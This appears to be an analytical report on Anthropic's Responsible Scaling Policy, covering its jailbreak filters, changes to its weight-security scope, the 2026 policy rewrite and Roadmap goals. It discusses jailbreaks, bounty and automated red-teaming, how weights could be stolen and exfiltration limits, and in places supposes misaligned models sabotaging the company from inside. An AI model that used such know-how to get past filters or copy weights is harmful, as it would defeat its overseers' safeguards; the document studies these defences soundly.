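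Anthropic called this a precaution, but explained in the same announcement that its policy requires the higher standard for any model it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. By that description, uncertainty was enough to require the higher standard, and releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have been hard to defend. A framework could plausibly change a decision in this way, since a company with no such rule could look at the same ambiguous results and wait for better evidence before applying the higher standard.

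A developer waiting for clear evidence of biological risk would have waited a long time. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on this risk. They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

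Anthropic applied the new safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which came out the same day. Sonnet 4 had improved less on the weapons tests and stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic seems to have used the threshold to decide which model got the filters. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible might have put them on both. The filters were also narrower than the threshold, since at first they covered only biological weapons.

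Anthropic did not expect the filters to work all the time. In its safeguards report, it predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. It planned to find such jailbreaks through rewards, monitoring and paid searches of online forums, and then to retrain the filters. In one experiment, retraining on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

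### Karnofsky's testimony

Holden Karnofsky gave the most detailed account of the policy's role on the day Anthropic released version 3.0. He wrote that Anthropic's models were more robust to jailbreaks, for the uses its filters target, than they would have been without something very much like the policy. He called this a partial success story and a proof of concept.

Karnofsky was in a good position to know. About a year after Anthropic adopted the policy, he started spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus, and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. But he is far from neutral, since he promoted such policies in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, and led the work on version 3.0.

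His account is useful mainly because it gives a mechanism, which has three parts.

- **Research priorities.** Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to make models robust to jailbreaks.
- **Coordination.** A filter needs help from teams with different managers and goals. Engineers have to build it into the product and keep it fast and cheap. Others have to deal with customers whose legitimate questions it blocks, decide who gets an exemption, and make sure that partners who host Claude run the same filter. The policy told all of them that the company had publicly committed to this goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer was involved in the decisions that could affect it.
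- **Explanation.** Anthropic published a report on why its safeguards met the standard. When staff later considered an exemption or a change to the filters, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

The coordination argument is the most convincing of these. Research groups often invent safeguards that their companies never fully adopt, because adoption means extra work for people who have other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some teams would have cared about jailbreaks, and protection would have been weak. He also notes that this is an odd goal by ordinary business standards.

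The paper on the classifiers partly supports him. In January 2025, more than a year before his account, Sharma and colleagues stated in a footnote that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. The company therefore could not have invented the connection in 2026 to defend its record. But the footnote doesn't show that the researchers would have worked on something else without the policy, since people at a safety-minded company might say the same about work they already wanted to do.

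The policy also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to do this work, as such policies are meant to. Anthropic couldn't sell a model that had passed the weapons threshold without adequate safeguards, so its next big launch depended on the filters. In February 2025, it wrote that it hoped the filters would let it release such models.

Karnofsky also had a reason to emphasise coordination in his testimony, although this doesn't make his account wrong. He was defending a new version of the policy that replaced the commitment to pause with public goals. He thought most of the old policy's force had come from everyone at the company knowing that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and much less from the threat of a pause. The filters are his best example of this. If building them had required the threat of a delayed launch, they would be evidence against the change he was defending.

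He was also quite unsure whether robustness in this narrow area had been worth the energy and priority it received. He conceded that the researchers might have spent their time better on something else, and he wondered whether moderate protection on many topics would be better than strong protection on a few. These doubts make him a more credible witness, since they are less flattering to the company. A framework can still have a large added effect on a safeguard that wasn't the best use of the effort.

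### When other developers added filters

If Anthropic would not have added its filters without something like its policy, developers without a comparable requirement should have been slower to add filters, or have added weaker ones. The dates when developers added their filters provide a rough test of this.

| Date | Developer | Filter | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | General misuse classifiers for GPT-4 | No, OpenAI had no framework |
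| April 2024 | Meta | Llama Guard 2, a downloadable classifier with a category for weapons of mass destruction | No, Meta had no framework until February 2025 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | A monitor on o3 and o4-mini that blocks risky biological and chemical requests | No, OpenAI rated both models below High |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Yes, because Anthropic couldn't rule out the threshold |
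| July 2025 | OpenAI | A two-stage biology filter on ChatGPT agent | Required sufficient misuse safeguards at High, but no particular filter |
| August 2025 | Google | Stronger weapons safeguards with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Not clearly, since Google reported only an early warning |
| August 2025 | xAI | Filters against biological misuse, reported in the Grok 4 model card | Not clearly, since xAI finished its framework the same month |

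The dates for Google and xAI are when the companies reported their safeguards, and either may have had some form of them earlier. The safeguards also differ a lot in strength. Anyone who downloads Meta's models can run them without Llama Guard 2. GPT-4's classifiers covered misuse in general.

The table is evidence against the simple claim that developers need a framework to build a filter. OpenAI and Meta had classifiers for harmful content before they had frameworks. OpenAI also put a filter specifically for biological and chemical threats on its products five weeks before Anthropic did, though OpenAI's framework didn't require one for the models involved.

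### Policy, capability or example

Rising capability best explains when developers added these safeguards. Four competing developers reported specialised safeguards within about four months, when their models were all getting better at biology. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the stronger safeguards at the three leading developers. No company wants its chatbot to help someone make a pathogen, and even xAI, which had weakened its framework between the draft and final versions, added filters.

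But a company responds to a capability only if it tests for it and has decided what result would be worrying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done both, and were running the tests under their frameworks. OpenAI may also have added its April filter to prepare early for a High rating, just as Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 protections before it knew whether it would need them. Frameworks may therefore have contributed to filters that they didn't yet require. But the early tests of GPT-4 suggest that some of the testing would have happened without frameworks.

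Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that some had implemented classifiers "in a similar vein to our ASL-3 defenses". The dates allow for some influence, since Anthropic published its paper about ten weeks before OpenAI's April filter and activated ASL-3 about two months before OpenAI's July one. But acting first isn't evidence that others copied Anthropic, and Anthropic cites no decision at another company that its example changed.

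The designs don't suggest much copying either. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as a quick classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology and, if it is, passes it to a second check that uses more computing power. Anthropic's 2025 filters had no such first stage. Anthropic later adopted a two-stage design, and its researchers discuss OpenAI's system as related work, so if either company borrowed the idea, it was more likely Anthropic.

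The law is another possible influence, since Google and xAI reported their safeguards in the same month that the European Union's duties took effect.

For Anthropic itself, the policy probably affected the quality of the filters more than their existence. Without a policy, Anthropic might still have added some biological filter by August 2025, as its competitors did. In that case, the policy would have had a modest effect on timing, bringing the filter forward by about three months. It would also account for any lasting difference between the filter Anthropic built and the one it would have built under ordinary commercial pressure. That difference could be the larger effect, given how many teams had to cooperate to make the filters work on every platform and keep them in place despite customer complaints.

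Karnofsky's claim is about this difference in quality, and a list of dates can't test it. A better test would have the same attackers spend the same number of hours on several companies' filters. Even if Anthropic's filters were the hardest to break, that might be because its researchers are better at building filters, or care more about them, than those at other companies.

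## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who copied Claude's weights to another computer could run the model without Anthropic's filters, monitoring or account bans. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests would be copied with the weights, but Anthropic wrote in 2023 that further training could almost certainly remove it for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

Most of a model's cost goes into finding its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running such a model. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer it from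 the weights.

A developer that discovers a jailbreak can retrain its filters within days, but it can't recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. According to RAND, a leading model has already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice.

### From the 2023 wording to version 2.2

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to meet the ASL-3 security standard before training an ASL-3 model. Under that standard, non-state attackers had to be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights". States and other advanced attackers should not be able to steal them "without significant expense". Under a footnote, the non-state category excluded about ten groups with state-level resources or backing.

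The policy didn't define how much expense was significant, and a government might consider $10 million cheap for a model that cost many times more to train. But the clause required some defence against any state that wanted the weights.

That clause was gone by March 2025. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standard is whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques but excludes those that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic excludes the latter because its tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The changelog dates the new scope to version 2.0, in October 2024, and calls it a clarification. "Clarification" seems too mild a word, since a state that wanted Claude's weights would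 presumably target Anthropic.

Version 2.1 also covered theft by Anthropic's own employees. A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic expanded the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

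Whether an insider counts as sophisticated depends on their access, not their skill. An engineer of ordinary ability who can request an hour on one of these systems qualifies, but a highly skilled hacker in the accounts department without such access is classed as a basic insider.

| Attacker | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to succeed | In scope | In scope |
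| States using broad, untargeted attacks | Significant expense | In scope | In scope |
| States targeting Anthropic | Significant expense | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | No separate standard, but an insider-threat programme | In scope | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No separate standard, but an insider-threat programme | In scope | Out of scope |
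| Employees working for a state | No separate standard, but an insider-threat programme | Out of scope only if highly sophisticated | Out of scope |

The main text of version 2.2 still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and only a footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" in its version history.

### The dispute over the change

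Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Critics quickly accused the company of weakening its security requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. They asked why Anthropic had changed the wording a week before it applied if its security already met the old version.

They also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase covers any system on which staff can work with the weights directly, the exclusion might apply to a large share of the technical staff. It could also weaken protection against attackers the standard still covers, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. Employees can also judge their company's security fairly easily by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. If the standard doesn't require protection against them,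 finding an easy way to do it no longer shows that the company is breaking its policy.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry about those models was that they might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

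The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a claim about likelihood. In the previous three months, outsiders had found a universal jailbreak for a version of the filters, while nobody is known to have stolen Claude's weights. But a single thief could put the weights online for everyone, so having few potential thieves is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to try. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that theft would allow the persistent, unrestricted use central to its concerns about weapons.

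The argument about AI research is weaker. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would be valuable to a less careful developer, who could use a stolen copy to catch up. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would not have needed stronger security until a model could dramatically accelerate progress, meaning roughly two years of progress in one.

None of this proves that Anthropic was breaking its policy before May 14. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and Anthropic may have relied on such measures until the new wording took effect. It may also have decided that the old footnote committed it to more than it had intended. The critics acknowledged some of these possibilities, and they also acknowledged that other developers had made weaker security commitments. Still, the timing is decent evidence that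 Anthropic found the old wording at least inconvenient.

### What Anthropic built

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. For example, employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews.

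Anthropic described many of the controls as best practice at other security-conscious organisations. It singled out one as more unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit takes advantage of the size of frontier models, which can take up terabytes. An engineer could memorise the main features of a model's architecture, but has to copy the weights through some channel, and this takes time:

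minimum time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate at which data can leave

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, a little over two days at 10 megabytes per second, or about 23 days at one megabyte per second. A lower limit on transfer speed gives the company more time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

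In its announcement, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It expected them to eventually become strict enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the company's system, so they were evidently not that strict when ASL-3 took effect. But Anthropic said that setting them had already forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

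Anthropic had planned most of the other measures mentioned here for some time. It had discussed two-person approval in July 2023, before it had a policy. Its first policy called for computers that run only approved software and for honeypots, decoys that reveal intruders. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it said that many of the measures were already in place. Neither the 2023 list nor the 2024 one includes limits on outgoing data, so these may well have been added later, although both lists were summaries.

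Anthropic also expected the standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work in security or related roles. In May 2025 the share was 5.2 percent, which the company said fulfilled the commitment. Anthropic didn't give an earlier figure, so the size of the increase is unclear.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's study provides a scale for judging how demanding the standard was, with five security levels defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

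| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND's SLs are numbered like Anthropic's ASLs but are not equivalent to them. The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 covers somewhat less than SL3, because RAND puts insiders at SL3. The 2023 wording went somewhat further because it included a clause about states.

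To develop the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study isn't fully independent of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic consulted the study's authors on the 2023 security measures, and RAND thanks Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

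RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. One reason is that commercial models have to be available to customers over the internet. SecurityWeek quotes the study's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible".

Several groups have tried to change that since 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including national security leaders and decision-makers from AI companies, are helping to develop a standard and a technical roadmap. Some people working on SL5 think that developers who want the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029 must start now, because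 secure buildings and hardware take years to plan.

Developers don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts leading developers at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, those developers are still far from able to stop a determined state.

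### How much the policy changed

Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security a mixture of success and failure. He says it prompted a concerted company-wide effort to reach the ASL-3 standard, in which Anthropic expanded its security capacity more aggressively, focused more on the weights and put more work into limiting outgoing data. He thinks the extra capacity was good but has mixed feelings about the focus on weights and outgoing data, since the same effort might have provided broader protection against many kinds of attack.

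He also says people at Anthropic were confused about what the standard required. It could be read as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but, in his opinion, not reasonably achievable.

The standard can be read in two ways. A company could argue that it was "highly protected" because it had followed industry frameworks, hired enough security staff and planned its audits, which are all among the standard's criteria. A careful technology company might do most of this anyway. Or the company could take "highly protected" literally and try to show that a well-funded criminal group would fail even with help from an engineer. Version 2.2 moved the standard toward the first, easier reading by excluding the engineer.

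Improvements in security are harder to attribute to the policy than improvements in filters. Karnofsky found resistance to jailbreaks an odd goal for a business, but any business wants to protect an asset that was very expensive to make. Anthropic would probably have hired more security staff as its models became more valuable, even without a policy. The limits on outgoing data are better evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, because they are unusual, they protect the weights in particular, and Karnofsky links the extra work on them to the policy. But they are also among the changes whose value he questions.

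The narrower wording doesn't show that the security effort was fake. If Anthropic had failed to meet the standard and had no adequate temporary measures, its policy would have required it to delete the new model's weights. This gave the company a strong incentive both to finish its security work and to remove any requirement it couldn't meet, and it probably did both in the same spring.

In one respect, Anthropic's practice went further than version 2.2 of its policy required. Two-person approval makes theft harder for the employees that version 2.2 excluded from the threats it covered, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against sophisticated insiders. But after the change, failing to do so would not break its policy. In 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to meet higher security standards for more dangerous models.

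### What outsiders can check

In this case, the change in wording is much easier to check than the security itself, because Anthropic publishes its old policies and a marked-up comparison of versions 2.1 and 2.2.

| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Which attackers did each version cover? | The full text and date of each version |
| Does Anthropic follow general security standards? | Certifications such as ISO 27001, which involve outside audits but don't test whether a particular attacker could steal the weights |
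| How many staff work on security? | Anthropic's figure of 5.2 percent, without a breakdown |
| How strict are the limits on outgoing data? | Anthropic's description, without a rate |
| How many employees did version 2.2 exclude? | No figure |
| Did Anthropic meet the older wording? | No published assessment |

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because knowing the exact rate at which an alarm goes off would help a thief. But Anthropic could publish the share of employees that version 2.2 excluded without revealing much that a thief could use. It could also let an outside auditor judge whether its security had met the older wording. In its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were good enough. Developers had already published little to show that they kept their White House promise on weight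 security.

Outsiders sometimes learn more about a developer's security when it fails. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group could use the model, which is much less serious than having its weights. A limit designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving the developer's systems would not have kept the group out.

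## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but the higher levels looked much harder to reach. In February 2026, before any of its models had reached them, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the requirement to pause if safeguards were late.

### ASL-4 and ASL-5

In 2023, Anthropic had only a rough idea of ASL-4. In a statement for that year's AI summit in Britain, it wrote that a model would reach the level by acting with near-human autonomy or by becoming the world's main source of a serious security threat, such as bioweapons. The company would then probably need to understand the model's inner workings in detail, which no developer could yet do, to make an "affirmative case" that the model was safe.

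Anthropic also wrote that it had to define ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3, and version 1.0 of the policy contained a similar promise. Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

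Anthropic did about half of what it had promised. Version 2.1 of its policy described two capabilities that would require more than ASL-3: substantially helping a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and dramatically speeding up AI research. But Anthropic never worked out the matching safeguards in detail, and in February 2026 it still called its higher levels "largely undefined".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that people at the company expected these levels to require protecting Anthropic's weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making its filters robust against them too. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause development, perhaps for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect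 would be similar.

Anthropic gave related reasons in its announcement. One company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone, and RAND had judged that its own top security level could not yet be reached. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models became this dangerous, but American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The ambiguous results of its biological tests also weakened its public case for action. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

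Karnofsky also argues that the old policy would have put staff under constant pressure to argue that a model hadn't crossed a higher threshold, because admitting that it had would have had drastic consequences for the company. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic faced a similar judgment about a lower threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. There is no evidence that pressure changed the determination, but the judgment was subjective enough that it could have.

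### What replaced the old levels

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated what it plans to do "regardless of what any other company does" from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
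| Helping expert teams make new and worse ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model that people rely on heavily | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the model won't make a later catastrophe much more likely |
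| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Finish ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, audit the models, and get outside review | A strong argument that leading states, the company's own insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

The two columns differ most in the last row. Anthropic plans to explore extreme security, but it recommends that the industry actually have security near SL4. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

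Two new kinds of document support the plan. Anthropic published the first Risk Report with version 3.0 and must publish another every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models, their dangers and its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk given competitors' models, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors. The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its own progress.

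*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, described in an appendix. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then match their safety before going ahead. Neither situation is likely in a close race between companies that keep their safeguards secret. Karnofsky himself thinks these commitments have little upside or downside and mainly signal intentions.

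### What "regardless" implies for depth

A plan that doesn't depend on competitors may still depend on the policy. Measuring a commitment's depth means comparing it with what Anthropic would do without its framework, rather than what it would do without competitors. The security projects in the last row could therefore be deep commitments if Anthropic would never have funded them without the framework.

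But the way Anthropic chose its plans probably makes them shallower. Karnofsky says that for each Roadmap goal, the company asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. This is sensible management, but it favours work that staff already wanted to do. The plan in the first row mostly codifies existing practice, since the ASL-3 protections had been in place for nine months, though a promise to keep them may still matter if someone later wants to cut them.

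At the top of the scale, the policy's text clearly requires less than it did before the rewrite. As Downs and colleagues would predict, a deep commitment didn't last when criticism was almost the only penalty for dropping it. Anthropic rewrote the commitment openly, before breaking it, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

It's less clear how much the old policy would have improved safety. Karnofsky doesn't believe that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the duty to pause demanded a lot on paper but would have achieved little once a pause became expensive. Its added effect would have come earlier, from the work people did while they still expected Anthropic to honour it.

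### The dispute over the dropped duty

The critics' best evidence is the text of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that he should hold the company accountable. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

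Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in voluntary self-government. In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he said the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He thought Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the policy, since doing so because of an old promise would look like self-sabotage.

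Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily read the original as a binding promise, and wishes it hadn't given that impression so strongly. He says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

His main argument is that a public goal changes conduct most effectively when it is ambitious but achievable, as robustness to jailbreaks was. The goals for ASL-4 and ASL-5 were not close to achievable, so they encouraged arguments about whether a model had crossed a threshold rather than work on safeguards. He also worries that rules with a high business cost and a modest safety benefit will turn a company against safety work in general.

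This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of goals at one company, and Karnofsky, who is judging them, designed the replacement policy. The jailbreak example also partly counts against his argument, because Anthropic could not yet achieve robustness when it set that goal. He says the old goals came from abstract views about what would make risk low, not from estimates of what was achievable. If Anthropic had adopted only goals that its teams already considered doable, it might not have chosen the one he now regards as a success.

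Much of the disagreement is about competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification: if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". One critic answered that a cautious developer stops being cautious if it moves as fast as a reckless one to keep up.

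ARC Evals foresaw this problem in 2023 and advised developers to include an exception in their policies for when rivals rushed ahead. A company using the exception was supposed to tell its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and to take responsibility for continuing. Anthropic could have kept the old duty until it needed such an exception. Karnofsky thinks this wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he leans against it. He now believes the 2023 advice overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger.

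Version 3.0 retains part of that advice. If Anthropic considers the risk across the industry high and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, it must compare itself with them and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the 2023 design required a company to stop unless it openly invoked an exception, while version 3.0 lets it continue if it explains why. Having to make an embarrassing public declaration is a weak restraint, but probably a stronger one than having to include a paragraph in a long report.

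Anthropic also still has an external duty of this general kind. Karnofsky says lawmakers have not come close to requiring pauses or ambitious safeguards, but a critic replied that the European Union's Code of Practice already makes acceptable risk a condition for going ahead with a model. Anthropic sets the acceptable level itself, so the strength of this duty is not yet clear.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

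Anthropic set the Roadmap's first goals on February 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of five goals that the company has since completed or retired. The last column gives an estimate based on what the company was already doing and what other reasons it had to pursue each goal.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome | Likely without the Roadmap? |
|---|---|---|---|
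| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6, 2026 | Probably in some form, perhaps later |
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 | Uncertain |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Met March 29 | Probably |
| Publish a set of policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Met by July 8 | Probably |
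| Check systematically that training and behaviour fit Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly unmet | Mostly existing practice |

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could match its bounty participants on chemical and biological weapons. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because this was a research problem. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, using the same eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters. Across the 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

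Anthropic chose the test and graded the result, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been hard to hide. It is less certain that the Roadmap caused the success. Models improved quickly during 2026, which made automated attacks easier to build, and Anthropic had good reasons to want a faster way to test its filters. The Roadmap may have led Anthropic to build the system sooner, or to compare it properly with human testers.

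The security projects are more likely to go beyond what Anthropic would have done anyway, since they offer little immediate commercial benefit. One was to explore how the company would work under extreme security, such as isolated networks. Anthropic moved the deadline for an initial study from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It later reported that it had built test environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, but had not focused on physical security. The other project was to develop a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. Anthropic built a working prototype and began signing all of its internal model traffic, which has already caught one harmless glitch.

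Two other goals provide unusually direct evidence of what Anthropic would do without them. After the report on data retention, Anthropic had to either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It decided not to set one, explaining that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". The company therefore thought that another Roadmap goal would add little in this area.

The goal on Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, largely described work already under way. Anthropic wrote in February that its current practices were "already fairly similar". One addition was a regular check of a representative sample of training data. The company ran it, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively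 than it had intended.

This was the only one of the five goals that Anthropic clearly failed to meet in full. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to try not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. It gave a different reason here, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals work best for alignment. Still, its October 19 update left alignment without a dated goal, while security, safeguards and policy each had at least one.

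### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Most of the changes were small, but several concerned the research threshold. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic explained that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Researchers might get twice as much done without doubling the pace of progress, because it also depends on computing power.

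The threshold is higher than the word "double" may suggest. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

In version 3.4, on July 8, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. For example, the threshold isn't met if human researchers alone would now achieve threefold progress a year and AI raises this to the usual ninefold. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

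Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons as the ability to substitute for one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise develop them. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic share fully unredacted reports with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic must now disclose when it redacts the public version. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2, 2026.

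### The November 2026 trigger

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. It had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company amended the prospectus to say it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

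On November 5, METR, an outside reviewer, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed what it called the early warning threshold.

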